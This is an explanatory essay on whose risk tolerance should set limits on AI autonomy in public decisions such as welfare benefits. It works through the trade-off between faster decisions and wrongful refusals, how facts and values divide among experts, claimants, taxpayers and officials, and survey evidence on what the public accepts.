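# Whose Risk Tolerance Should Set the Limits of AI Autonomy in Public Decisions

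## What an autonomy limit is and why it needs a risk tolerance

An autonomy limit is a rule that states which steps of a public decision a computer system may take without a person's approval. Public bodies need such rules because they now use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide, and sometimes to decide outright, who gets a welfare benefit, a building permit or a tax bill. Governments in 35 of 36 member countries of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, use AI in at least one area of their work, according to the OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026). How much a system may do alone depends partly on how well it works and partly on how many mistakes somebody will accept for a faster or wider service. People differ about how many mistakes are acceptable, so every limit reflects somebody's risk tolerance, even if nobody considered whose it should be.

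The decisions in question are what lawyers call administrative decisions. *Automated decision-making and good administration* (Roehl, 2023) defines them as legally binding decisions that settle what is lawful in a specific case for a specific person or firm. Examples include granting unemployment benefit and rejecting an application to build a house. An automated decision is one that a computer system makes or largely determines, even if an official signs off on whatever appears on the screen.

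### The steps of a decision and the degrees of autonomy

A decision on a benefit claim has four steps. Somebody gathers the facts (payslips, a tenancy agreement, tax records), assesses them against the rules, decides, and carries out the decision by paying the money or sending a refusal letter. This division comes from research on how people work with machines. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) proposed a way to choose which functions to automate and to what extent. Each step can be automated to a different degree. An agency might let a system collect every document by itself but leave the decision to a caseworker.

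*Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (2024) summarises evidence that automating information gathering, assessment and the carrying out of decisions tends to bring more benefits, fewer problems and more acceptance than automating the decision itself. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020) suggests why. Systems that gather and analyse information can improve on unaided human performance even when they are right only 70% of the time, but when a system proposes a decision, the person must choose whether to comply, so the result depends on whether they trust the system to the right degree. This research concerns operators and machines in general, so a benefits agency should probably treat it as a starting assumption.

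Within a step, autonomy runs from giving advice to acting alone. The OECD (2022) distinguishes four degrees. Applied to the refusal of a housing benefit claim, they look like this:

- Human support: the system recommends a refusal, and the caseworker uses or ignores the recommendation.
- Human in the loop: the system issues the refusal if the caseworker agrees.
- Human on the loop: the system issues the refusal unless the caseworker vetoes it.
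- Human out of the loop: the system issues the refusal and no caseworker takes part.

If an AI system decides to refuse a claim and the caseworker is too busy to open the file, the claim waits when there is a human in the loop, because the system needs the caseworker's approval. With a human on the loop, the claimant gets a refusal that nobody has read, because the system's decision takes effect unless the caseworker intervenes.

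A system's capability does not determine which of these degrees of autonomy it has. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that autonomy is a design decision, since a very capable system has low autonomy if its developers make it consult its user before each action, and a weak one can run unattended on a narrow task. Their scale has five levels, named after the role left to the user, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. So a better test score does not change an autonomy limit unless someone decides to change it.

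Both scales describe the relation between a system and the person who works with it. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the request. In a benefits office, that is the caseworker or the agency, so the scale leaves out the claimant, who has to live with any mistakes.

AI agents are systems that pursue a goal over many steps using software tools. They let an agency delegate whole cases rather than only single tasks. In *Where should governments start with agentic AI?*, Ommundsen (2026) imagines a housing benefit claim that arrives at nine on a Sunday evening. By Monday morning it has passed document checks, eligibility assessments by three agencies and final approval, without any government employee logging in.

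### What speed costs

Two kinds of mistake matter in decisions about benefits. A wrongful refusal denies a benefit to someone entitled to it, and a wrongful payment grants one to someone who is not. Access is the share of entitled people who receive the service. Safeguards are protections against wrong decisions, such as human review, explanation, appeal and audit. An agency wants fast decisions, few mistakes, high access and strong safeguards, but it can seldom improve one of these without worsening another.

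Speed also matters, because people apply for benefits when they are short of money, and a late decision prolongs their hardship and anxiety. The Council of Europe's 21 principles of good administration, which Roehl cites, include handling cases quickly, along with equal treatment and the duty to give reasons. Keeping everything in human hands also carries risks, and the OECD's *How artificial intelligence is accelerating the digital government journey* lists inaction among those governments have to manage, alongside the risk of excluding people.

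Faster decisions often come with more wrongful refusals. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use*, point out that welfare systems often focus on detecting fraud, which makes them more likely to err by refusing people who are entitled to benefits. An agency can reduce wrongful payments by setting its system to treat more claims as suspicious, but some of those claims will be valid. Official figures tend to show only the gain in speed. The Australian agency behind Robodebt, a scheme that raised welfare debts automatically and ended in a Royal Commission, wrote in its 2019–20 annual report that it had processed 1.3 million claims for unemployment benefit in 55 days, a volume that would normally take two and a half years. As Dong and colleagues note, such reports do not make clear whether the speed reduced accuracy.

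Safeguards take staff time, which automation is supposed to save. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, reports a dispute among American officials over this problem. Rudolf Rojas, who manages IT programmes and security at the Department of Agriculture, said the department no longer had the resources to keep a person in the loop, and would let agents run alone if they had minimal privileges and the agency monitored them continuously. Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection wanted to keep the person. Both were talking mostly about computer security, where a mistake harms the agency first. A benefits office has the same staffing problem, but there a mistake harms the claimant. Roehl's interviews with 43 insiders of Danish public administration suggest that someone has to maintain the safeguards. Roehl concludes that automation can be expected to bring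 risks to good administration, while the opportunities need active attention from managers.

A quick, simple process may bring in people who would otherwise give up, but the fear of a false fraud accusation can keep entitled people from applying. Applicants also use AI. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 possible cases, from 11 jurisdictions, in which AI-assisted requests overwhelmed a public service. Some German social courts, for instance, blame AI-generated claims for most of a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025. Governments can respond fastest by adding fees and other obstacles, but these often make access less equal and can make applying harder for people without AI.

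### Perceiving a risk and tolerating it

Risk perception is how likely and how bad someone thinks a harm is. Risk tolerance is how much added chance of that harm they accept for a given benefit, and the point past which no benefit is enough. The two are easy to confuse in a survey or a public meeting. Someone may oppose an automated system because they believe it wrongly refuses three claimants in ten, then drop the objection on learning that the figure is nearer one in ten. Their perception of the risk has changed, but not their tolerance for it. Two other people may agree on every number in an audit and on what a refusal does to a family, yet still disagree about whether to switch the system on. Their tolerances differ, so another audit would not settle the disagreement.

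Organisations have risk tolerances too. Will quotes Joe Croghan of the National Institutes of Health, the American medical research agency, as saying that a research body naturally has a high tolerance for risk, and that AI has let it reach the point of failure in days instead of months. An early failure is often useful in research, but it is hard to see what a claimant gains from one.

For benefits, risk tolerance can be measured as an exchange rate: the extra wrongful refusals, in percentage points, that a person accepts for each week saved. The idea comes from experiments by Dong and colleagues, who asked people in the United States to choose between a public servant who takes eight weeks to process a claim and an AI program that is one to six weeks faster but wrongly rejects 5 to 30% more claims. Their answers across all 36 combinations show this rate, which differs between groups.

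Write *r* for a person's exchange rate. The person accepts automation if two conditions hold:

*r* × weeks saved ≥ added wrongful refusals, in percentage points

total rate of wrongful refusal < the person's refusal line

The refusal line is the error rate at which no amount of time saved justifies the errors. Without it, a fast enough system would be allowed to refuse almost anybody, because the time it saved would outweigh its errors.

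To illustrate the test, suppose 100,000 entitled people apply for a benefit each year. Caseworkers take 8 weeks and wrongly refuse 5% of them, while an automated system takes 2 weeks and wrongly refuses 12%.

| | Caseworkers | System | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for a decision | 8 weeks | 2 weeks | 6 weeks less |
| Total waiting per year | 800,000 weeks | 200,000 weeks | 600,000 weeks less |
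| Rate of wrongful refusal | 5% | 12% | 7 points more |
| Wrongful refusals per year | 5,000 | 12,000 | 7,000 more |

The numbers are made up but plausible. The changes in speed and error are both within the range that Dong and colleagues chose as realistic. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Going to Work at City Hall* (2026) reports that Virginia cut its permit processing times by nearly 80% with the help of AI agents.

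The system saves six weeks but adds seven percentage points of error, so a person needs an exchange rate of at least 7/6, or about 1.17 points per week, to accept it. Someone with a rate of 1 would accept only six added points for six weeks, so they would reject the system. Someone with a rate of 1.5 would accept up to nine, so they would accept the system if their refusal line is above 12%. Someone with a rate of 2 but a refusal line of 10% would reject it however fast it gets. Making the system faster would do little to win people over, since even an instant decision would save only eight weeks and still require a rate of 7/8. Cutting wrongful refusals from 12% to 8% would lower the required rate to 0.5.

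The system saves 600,000 weeks of waiting but causes 7,000 wrongful refusals, so it saves about 86 weeks for each one. Accepting the system means judging that turning away one more entitled person is no worse than 86 weeks of waiting spread over many other people's claims. The figure of 86 slightly overstates the benefit, because the 600,000 weeks include time saved by people who only get a wrong answer sooner.

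The test is crude in other ways. It gives the sixth week saved the same value as the first, which is doubtful for someone whose rent is due in the third week. It has no term for people simply preferring that a human decide. The example also leaves out wrongful payments, people who never apply, and refusals that an appeal would later reverse.

### Why accuracy data cannot supply the exchange rate

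An agency can measure the 5%, the 12%, the 8 weeks and the 2 weeks. *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback* (2023) gives a formal argument that better measurements of this kind will not tell the agency where to set the limit. Without knowing how a person values the different outcomes, right and wrong, we can't say whether that person is better or worse off with an imperfect algorithm than with a perfectly accurate one. The harm of an error depends on the person who suffers it, so it can't be worked out from an error rate, which describes only the system and the cases it receives.

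When people have unequal amounts at stake, the most accurate system need not be the one that serves them best. *Welfare-Optimal Classification with Accuracy Auctions* (2026) compares classifiers trained to be right as often as possible with classifiers trained to do people the most good, given that a correct decision is worth more to some than to others. The two aims produced different classifiers on a standard American dataset for predicting income. In some settings a small loss of accuracy came with a large gain in welfare, and in one, welfare rose 23% while accuracy fell 21%. These are simulations on income data, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for decisions about benefits.

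An agency also cannot work out the exchange rate from a claimant's circumstances. If a claimant has no savings, each week of waiting hurts more than it would hurt someone with money in the bank, which pushes the exchange rate up. But a wrongful refusal also hurts more, which pushes it down. The agency has to ask to find out which effect is larger.

### Whose tolerance might count

Four groups have some claim to be asked how much risk is acceptable. AI experts know how systems fail and how often. Officials, from caseworkers to ministers, run the service and answer for its results. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, gives senior officials the job of defining how much risk a public body will take, and proposes that the body sort its uses of AI partly by whether an error can be undone. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that developers, caseworkers and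 programme managers learn a good deal about claimants' needs from the cases they see, but warn that a technical outlook can lead them to overrate some performance measures.

Taxpayers pay for the staff, the software and the wrongful payments, and many of them may need the benefit one day. Affected people are those whose cases the system decides. They cannot switch to another provider, as AlgorithmWatch's *ADM in the public sector* observes, and a cut in benefits can threaten their livelihood. In the invented example, they experience both the shorter waits and the 7,000 additional refusals.

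The groups overlap, since claimants pay taxes and caseworkers can lose their jobs and become claimants. The affected people also include those who were entitled to the benefit but decided not to apply after hearing about the system, and no agency has them on file.

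## Deciding who has a say, and on which question

If a public body asks claimants, experts, officials and taxpayers whether AI should decide housing benefit claims, each answer will mix facts with values. The facts include how often the system wrongly refuses people, how long claimants wait and who suffers from its mistakes. The main question of value is how bad a wrongful refusal is compared with another week's wait. A group with a strong claim to answer the factual questions can have a weak claim to answer the question of value, or the reverse, so the body should separate them before deciding whom to ask.

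### Leaving the facts to experts

A claimant may know exactly what went wrong in their own case but not what happened in the other 99,999, which an auditor with access to the files can find out. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) reports the view of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered risk analysis, that in a democracy a technologist's role ends with measuring the risks, and society decides how much risk to tolerate.

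Experts' knowledge of facts is not a reason to give them extra power over questions of value. Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010) point out in *Democracy and Proportionality* that technical knowledge helps someone judge whether a policy will achieve its goals, but doesn't necessarily help them understand other people's interests or make them want to advance those interests. Experts may still influence a decision by persuading the people who make it.

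A formula in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) keeps the two kinds of question apart. The study is about whether to offer a donated kidney to patients in the usual order or outside it, but the same reasoning works for benefits. Suppose a system estimates the probability *p* that a claimant is entitled. Count the harm of a wrongful payment as 1 and the harm of a wrongful refusal as *β*. Paying the claim has an expected cost of 1 − *p*, and refusing it has an expected cost of *βp*. Paying is therefore at least as good as refusing when

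*p* ≥ 1 / (1 + *β*)

Experts can estimate *p*, but *β* is a value judgment. If a wrongful refusal is four times as bad as a wrongful payment, the system should pay anyone with at least a 20% chance of being entitled. If it is half as bad, the threshold rises to about 67%. Two offices could run the same software and reach opposite decisions about a claimant with a 50% chance of being entitled, without either being wrong about the facts.

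The same reasoning can set an autonomy limit. Suppose the system can also pass the claim to a caseworker who always decides correctly, with a loss of 0.2 for the delay and staff time. The system should then refuse a claim by itself only when the chance of entitlement is below 5% if *β* is 4, or below 20% if *β* is 1.

### How values enter the measurements

The formula makes the division look too clean, because experts rely on values when they decide how much evidence is enough. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has judged the evidence strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We demand more certainty that a drug contains no lethal dose of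 poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. *Gatekeeping* (2026) quotes a later example from the philosopher Heather Douglas, in which an emergency room accepts many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while a criminal court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent.

Suppose an auditor checks 200 decisions about people who were entitled to payment and finds 16 wrongful refusals, or 8%. With such a small sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 13%. A minister wants to know whether the rate is below a limit of 10%. The auditor could be wrong either way, and the 200 files can't show which mistake is worse. If the auditor wrongly says yes, more claimants lose money they are owed than the minister meant to allow, while a wrong no may leave people waiting for a caseworker when they could have had a faster service.

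In 1956 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists should report probabilities and leave the decision to others. On his view, the auditor would give the minister only the range. Rudner had already answered an earlier version of this objection in his 1953 paper, arguing that a scientist who states a probability is accepting the hypothesis that the probability is correct. That answer seems a little hasty, since reporting a range commits the auditor to much less than declaring the system safe would.

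Douglas (2000) gives a better reply in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, which shows that values can affect a figure before anyone reports it. In her example, pathologists looked for liver tumours in female rats as part of a study of dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals. Experts evaluated the same slides in 1978, 1980 and 1990 and got different counts each time. The paper industry had requested the 1990 evaluation, in which seven pathologists could not agree and settled the classifications by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules afterwards. A regulator who sees only the totals can't undo the pathologists' choices about borderline growths, though treating them all as harmless tends to understate the danger to the public and treating them all as cancer tends to overstate it at a cost to industry.

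An audit of benefit decisions has borderline cases too. The auditor has to decide whether a refusal over one missing payslip was wrongful, whether to count refusals reversed on appeal, and what to do about people who gave up halfway through the form. The people who build a system face similar choices. *On Predicting Recidivism* (Biddle, 2020) argues this about software that predicts reoffending.

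Brian MacGillivray rejects the argument from inductive risk as applied to risk assessment and defends the ideal of value-free science. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, concede that his criticisms defeat some versions of the argument, but maintain that inquiry involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve. Douglas herself holds that values may affect how much evidence to demand for a claim, but that wanting the claim to be true is never evidence for it.

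So experts should still do the measuring, but others should have a say in the rules for it. Before an audit starts, the body can agree with claimants and officials on how to count borderline files and how sure the auditor must be. The auditor can then also publish what the result would be under other rules.

### The people a decision affects

The simplest basis for a say on values is the all-affected principle, which holds that people should be able to influence collective decisions that affect them (Fung and Gray, 2024, *The All-Affected Principle*). *The Right to AI* (2025) applies this principle to AI and warns that without participation, AI governance may become unaccountable and controlled by elites. Under the principle, both claimants and entitled people who are too afraid of the system to apply deserve a say.

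But a benefit decision also affects the claimant's children, the landlord waiting for the rent and every taxpayer. Political theorists call the difficulty of deciding where this list should end the boundary problem. The problem is circular, because whom a decision affects depends on what is decided, which depends on who decides. Robert Goodin, in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), argued that the consistent solution is to include everyone whose interests any possible outcome might affect, which on most questions could mean nearly everyone in the world.

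In a later chapter, *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024), Goodin argues that defining electorates by territory made sense only because neighbours used to be the people whose lives most affected one another. Geography was a proxy for who affects whom, and it has become a poor one. An agency's register of claimants is a proxy too, since it leaves out people who never applied. The chapter also discusses a rival principle that gives a say to everyone whom a law binds. That principle would include claimants and taxpayers but probably not the landlord.

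*Defining the demos* objects to the whole approach of widening the group that decides, arguing that we can instead limit what any group may do to other people. Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, likewise accepts that in an ideal world there might be no limit on who votes, but thinks there should be limits on what they vote about. Such limits are useful for benefits, because a guaranteed right of appeal protects claimants whom no consultation reached. But people still need to be asked, because somebody has to decide how long an appeal may take and how many wrongful refusals are tolerable in the meantime.

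The boundary problem is also less serious for a benefits agency than for a state. The agency isn't founding an electorate, so it can hear from many people and give some more say than others.

### Power in proportion to stakes

Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose that "power in any decision-making process should be proportional to individual stakes." A person's stake is how much the choice between the options affects their interests, meaning their flourishing and not just money. Feeling strongly about an issue doesn't count as a stake. On this view, equal votes suit a general election because everyone has roughly the same amount at stake.

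Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue for the rule partly from equal respect. When some people have far more at stake, equal votes, which equal respect is usually thought to require, put them at the mercy of people who hardly care about the result. The rule also protects autonomy. Most of us think that people should decide matters that concern only themselves, and it is a natural extension to give them more say over matters that concern them more than others. Finally, it follows mathematically that if people vote according to their interests, and each vote counts in proportion to what the voter stands to gain or lose, the option with the greatest total benefit wins. That total can give extra weight to the worst off. With one vote each, taxpayers who save a few pounds a year could outvote claimants who might lose their homes.

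Under this rule, a person's stake depends on which options are being compared. Claimants have a great deal at stake in a choice between a fast system that makes more mistakes and a slow one that makes fewer, but almost nothing when two suppliers offer equally fast and accurate systems. Taxpayers have a stake in that second choice because they care about the price. So no group has a fixed share of power over the AI system as a whole.

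Stakes show how much a choice matters to claimants but not which option they prefer, so the agency still has to ask them. For people who can't represent themselves, such as young children, Brighouse and Fleurbaey would give their share of power to whoever is most likely to take proper account of their interests. A welfare advice charity might hold that share for people who never applied.

One difficulty is that measuring stakes requires a view about what matters in a life and how much priority the poor deserve. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept this and say the measure should come from a theory of social justice. Another difficulty is deciding whether to apply the rule to each decision separately. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby compare that approach with a proposal to give everyone the same total voting power to spread over many decisions as they like. Someone who relies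 on the state for rent, medical care and a disability payment would have extra power over all three under the first approach, but would have to choose where to use their power under the second.

### Taxpayers and elected officials

Taxpayers can claim a say because they pay for the service. This argument has an unattractive history, since old voting systems excluded people without property partly because, as Brighouse and Fleurbaey recall, only taxpayers were thought to have a stake in politics. Paying for a benefit gives someone a stake in what it costs, including staff, software and wrongful payments. It gives them much less of a stake in whether a claimant waits six more weeks or runs a higher risk of wrongful refusal, since claimants bear both.

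This suggests that taxpayers and claimants should decide different questions. Taxpayers have a strong case for deciding how much money to spend and how many wrongful payments to accept. Within that budget, claimants have the stronger case for deciding how many weeks of waiting count as equal to one refusal. The two groups can't decide entirely separately, because a bigger budget could reduce both waiting and refusals. Neither group can set *β* alone, because it compares a harm to claimants with a cost to taxpayers.

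Elected officials can claim to speak for both groups, and voters can remove them. But officials delegate much of the work to agencies. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) explains that administrative law deals with agencies that know more than the legislatures that created them and may drift from their original goals. Its rules cover when a legislature may delegate, what it may delegate and which procedures keep the agency to its task. Caputo uses these rules to consider handing AI governance to AI systems, but they also raise a question about ordinary benefits, because a legislature that told an agency to pay claims promptly has not thereby agreed to seven more wrongful refusals per hundred entitled applicants.

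An election is a poor way to learn what error rate people accept. Voters choose between whole party programmes, and claimants of any one benefit are usually a minority. Officials are therefore better placed to make and answer for the final decision than to guess what claimants would tolerate.

### Risks people choose and risks imposed on them

People seem to accept more risk when they have chosen it. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), Starr compared accident statistics with the benefits of various activities in the United States and concluded that, for the same benefit, people accept roughly a thousand times more risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary ones, such as electricity supply.

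This method assumes that people accept the risks they currently live with. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Fischhoff and colleagues asked people directly. Seventy-six participants from the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, judged the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. They generally thought that current risks were too high, which undermines Starr's assumption. They accepted more risk from activities with greater benefits, and less from those that were new, poorly understood or involuntary. The group was small and unrepresentative, but the result supports Starr's view that people accept more risk when they choose it, though not his estimate that they accept a thousand times more.

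Claimants mostly have no choice about the system that handles their claims. Knowles and Richards (2021) observe in *The Sanction of Authority* that the public are subject to AI rather than users of it, so their distrust doesn't show up as lost customers. A claimant might reasonably demand a lower error rate from an imposed system than from one they had chosen. Starr's ratio concerns deaths, so nobody should apply it to benefits.

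An agency could make the risk more voluntary by offering claimants either an automated decision in two weeks or a caseworker's decision in eight. This would also let people act on their own risk tolerance. But a choice made under pressure is weak evidence of consent. Brighouse and Fleurbaey make this point about people whom poverty pushes into bad jobs, and it applies equally to a claimant who urgently needs money for rent.

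According to Khlaaf and Myers West, Starr also distinguished two ways to add up harm. One is to sum it, and the other is to treat each further day of harm to the same person as worse than the last, so that a year's disability for one person is worse than a day's disability for each of 365 people. In the invented example of 100,000 applicants, the 86 weeks saved for each added wrongful refusal were spread over many people, none of whom saved more than six weeks. Someone who adds up harm in the second way could accept all the arithmetic and still think the wrongful refusal outweighed the time saved.

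### Whether mistaken fears should count

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that people overrate dangers that come easily to mind and neglect how unlikely they are, and that officials should rely on expert analysis of costs and benefits. In *Fear of Democracy* (2006), Kahan, Slovic and colleagues reply that people's beliefs about risk often express their cultural values, so experts who set those beliefs aside may also set aside people's views of what a good society looks like. They call for procedures that are rational and respect different worldviews, rather than blindly following public fears.

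Sunstein (2006), in *Misfearing*, answered that cultural influence is one way limited reasoning leads people astray, not an alternative explanation. On this view, officials should respect people's values but needn't respect their factual errors. Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, responded that worldviews shape experts' risk assessments too, and that a commitment to democracy forbids dismissing the public's assessments as mere failures of reasoning. *Is cultural cognition an instance of “bounded rationality”?*, a later retrospective from Kahan's side, acknowledges that Sunstein's account of the psychology has become the orthodox one.

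That doesn't settle the political question, because a belief can have a faulty origin and still reflect something its holder cares about. An agency can correct a claimant's mistaken belief about the error rate and ask for their view again. If the claimant still objects, perhaps because they think a machine shouldn't judge whether someone is poor enough for help, the agency has learned something about their values. This won't work if claimants distrust the agency's figures, so someone independent should supply the figures.

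If a fear stops entitled people from applying, access falls even when the fear is mistaken, and an agency that cared only about facts would still have to count that effect.

### Two precedents from medicine

Medical regulators have faced a similar question and reached different answers. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medical devices, has used patients' own risk tolerance. In *Incorporating Patient-Preference Evidence into Regulatory Decision Making* (2015), Ho and colleagues asked several hundred American adults with obesity to choose between imaginary weight-loss devices with different benefits and dangers. The researchers used these choices to estimate the highest risk of death that patients would accept for a given weight loss.

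In January 2015 the FDA approved an implant that reduces appetite by blocking nerve signals between the stomach and the brain. It had missed its original weight-loss target in the main trial. The FDA said it had considered the survey, which showed that some patients would accept the risks for the expected weight loss.

Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England on which treatments are worth their cost, uses the values of the general public. Patients describe their own health in a questionnaire, but a sample of the public supplies the weights that measure how bad each state of health is. To set the original British weights, researchers asked roughly 3,000 adults to compare ten years in poor health with a shorter time in full health.

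Supporters of NICE's approach argue that the public pays for the service and that any member of it may fall ill. They add that people who don't know which illness they will get have less reason to favour one group of patients. Critics reply that healthy people are poor at imagining what illness is like. Patients often rate their own condition as less bad than the public does, because they have adapted to it. Using the public's ratings can therefore favour patients, since a cure appears to do more good when the illness is rated as worse.

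The FDA's approach fits the choice between waiting and wrongful refusal, because the same person bears the risk and receives the benefit. But the FDA needs only some patients to want an implant, since the others can decline it. Claimants usually can't decline an automated decision, so the system has to be acceptable to cautious claimants as well as bold ones. NICE's approach fits questions about the shared budget, such as how much to spend on caseworkers when the money could help other people. Even on those questions, the affected people describe what happens to them, and the public judges only how bad it is. A benefits agency could do the same by having claimants report how a late or wrongful decision affected their lives before asking taxpayers what they would pay to prevent one.

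A body setting an autonomy limit could divide the questions like this:

| Group | Question it may answer | Ground of its claim | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts and auditors | How often does the system make mistakes, how long do people wait, and who is harmed? | They have the skills and data to measure this | Their choices about what to count and how much evidence is enough involve values |
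| Claimants and other affected people | How many added wrongful refusals are worth a week saved, and where is the refusal line? | They bear both the waiting and the refusals | The agency can't identify all of them, and others pay for wrongful payments |
| Taxpayers and the general public | How much should the service cost, and how many wrongful payments are acceptable? | They fund the benefit and may need it one day | Most have little at stake in any refusal and may misjudge what it does to someone |
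| Caseworkers and managers | Which cases go wrong in practice, and which safeguards can staff maintain? | They see the cases and run the service | They may favour whatever eases their workload or meets their targets |
| Elected officials | How should the answers be combined, and what is the final limit? | They have a mandate and voters can remove them | Elections rarely turn on error rates, and claimants are a minority |

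## Measuring the trade-off, and what the general public accepts

If taxpayers are to decide how many wrongful payments to accept, somebody has to ask them in a way that produces a number. A poll on whether people trust AI in government won't, because a "yes" is compatible with almost any error rate. Researchers can get more precise answers by having people rate an automated system and a human official, choose between systems that differ in several respects, or say how many errors of one kind they would accept to avoid errors of another.

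### Rating a system against an official

The simplest experiment uses two versions of a short scenario, or vignette, one in which an official makes the decision and one in which a computer does. Each participant rates one version, picked at random, so any sizeable difference between the average ratings should come from the scenario and not from who read it.

In *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022) used four versions. They asked 1,598 Americans, recruited through a website for small paid tasks, about police searches, school admissions and the placement of refugees. Participants rated how fair the procedure was, from 1 (very unfair) to 7 (very fair), and how accurate they expected it to be.

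| Who decides | Average fairness | Average expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| An official alone | 4.89 | 4.90 |
| An official who sees the algorithm's assessment and always makes their own too | 5.20 | 5.20 |
| An official who usually relies on the algorithm | 4.84 | 5.01 |
| The algorithm alone, with no override | 4.64 | 4.83 |

The average rating rises from 4.64 with the algorithm alone to 5.20 with an official who always makes their own assessment, a gain of 0.56 points. Individual ratings vary a lot, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 1.55, so the gain is a modest 0.36 standard deviations. If we picked one reader of each version at random, the one who had read about the official would give the higher rating roughly 60% of the time.

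Ratings like these can't set an autonomy limit. All four averages are above the midpoint of 4, so participants on average found even the algorithm acting alone more fair than unfair. But nobody told them how often the algorithm made mistakes, and a score of 4.64 doesn't show whether they would have accepted a 12% rate of wrongful refusals.

### Choosing between systems

In a conjoint experiment, people choose between two profiles, such as two systems for processing visas, whose features researchers set at random. One system might be more accurate but cost more and allow no appeal. From thousands of these choices, researchers can estimate how much each feature matters without asking anyone about it separately.

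The usual measure is the average marginal component effect (AMCE), the change in the probability that people choose a system when one feature changes, averaged over all combinations of the other features. If people choose systems that allow an appeal 54.5% of the time and systems that don't 45.5% of the time, the AMCE of removing the appeal is 45.5 − 54.5 = −9 percentage points.

Horvath, James and colleagues (2023) found this effect for work visas in *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*. In December 2019 they showed 2,143 people in the UK five pairs of visa systems and five pairs of parking permit systems. Some participants read that local officials had little discretion over the parking permits, and others read that they had a lot. The table gives the change, in percentage points, in the probability of choosing a system.

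| Change in the system | Work visa | Parking permit, little discretion | Parking permit, much discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy rises from 80% to 99% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| Cost per application rises from £10 to £100 | −8 | −18 | −18 |
| No appeal | −9 | −11 | −12 |
| No information about how the algorithm works | −3 | −5 | −3 |
| Human share of the decision rises from none to 75% | +4 | +3 | +1 (not statistically significant) |

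These figures allow a rough comparison of the features in points of accuracy. For visas, a 19-point increase in accuracy raised the probability of choosing a system by 18 percentage points, or about 0.95 per point of accuracy. Giving officials 75% of the decision raised that probability by 4 percentage points, roughly the same effect as four points of accuracy. A right of appeal had the same effect as between nine and ten points. For parking permits with much discretion, a right of appeal mattered about as much as the increase from 80% to 99% accuracy.

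So an agency that gave up appeals to get a more accurate system could easily lose public support. The figures are less informative about wrongful refusals, because participants saw a single accuracy rate that combined them with wrongful approvals. Participants who would accept many errors of one kind but almost none of the other could not show this.

### Asking how many errors are acceptable

The most direct method is to name one kind of error and ask people how much of the other kind they would accept to avoid it. Environmental economists have long used a similar technique called contingent valuation. As the OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* explains, a questionnaire describes an imaginary market for something that has no real market, and people say what they would do in it.

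Sebastian Jilke, Elizabeth Bell and colleagues applied this idea to welfare in a survey of 2,250 Americans. Jilke and Bell describe the results in *What Does the Public Actually Think About the Access-Fraud Tradeoff?*, a post for Donald Moynihan's newsletter. Respondents imagined that asking for fewer documents would let 1,000 more eligible people receive benefits, but would also let some ineligible people receive them. On average, respondents would accept 192 ineligible people.

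Jilke and Bell conclude that the public puts a high value on access and is more willing to accept some fraud than the current policy debate suggests. That is fair if the alternative is zero tolerance. But the answer looks much stricter once we work out the value of *β*, the harm of a wrongful refusal when a wrongful payment counts as 1. Someone who accepts at most 192 ineligible recipients to let in 1,000 eligible ones treats the two harms as equal at that point:

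192 × 1 = 1,000 × *β*, so *β* = 0.192

On this reading, the average respondent thinks one wrongful payment is about as bad as denying payment to five eligible people. A system with this *β* would pay only claimants with at least an 84% chance of being entitled (1 / 1.192). Respondents who considered the two errors equally bad would have answered 1,000.

In criminal justice, people have tended to show the opposite preference. *Determinants of Citizen Acceptability of Predictive Tools in Children’s Social Care* (Bogiatzis-Gibbons, 2025) cites studies in which people would rather acquit a guilty person than convict an innocent one, though this preference is changing over time. Perhaps people think losing a benefit is much less serious than going to prison. They may also assume that eligible applicants could produce the documents if they tried, in which case *β* = 0.192 understates how much they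 object to a computer refusing someone who has done everything right.

To use the figure of 192, an agency would have to know how many ineligible people get in when it drops a particular document. Overall rates don't show this. Jilke and Bell report that estimates of fraud in SNAP, the American food assistance programme, are usually 1% or less, while about 18% of eligible households receive nothing. There may be room to improve access, but documents may differ greatly in how much fraud they prevent.

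People may also care about who misses out, not only how many. *Popular Support for Balancing Equity and Efficiency in Resource Allocation* examines online ads encouraging people to apply for SNAP. Americans broadly supported reaching a proportionate number of Spanish speakers, even if fewer people enrolled overall. A single ratio of errors can't reflect this preference because it counts every excluded person equally.

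### How wording changes the answer

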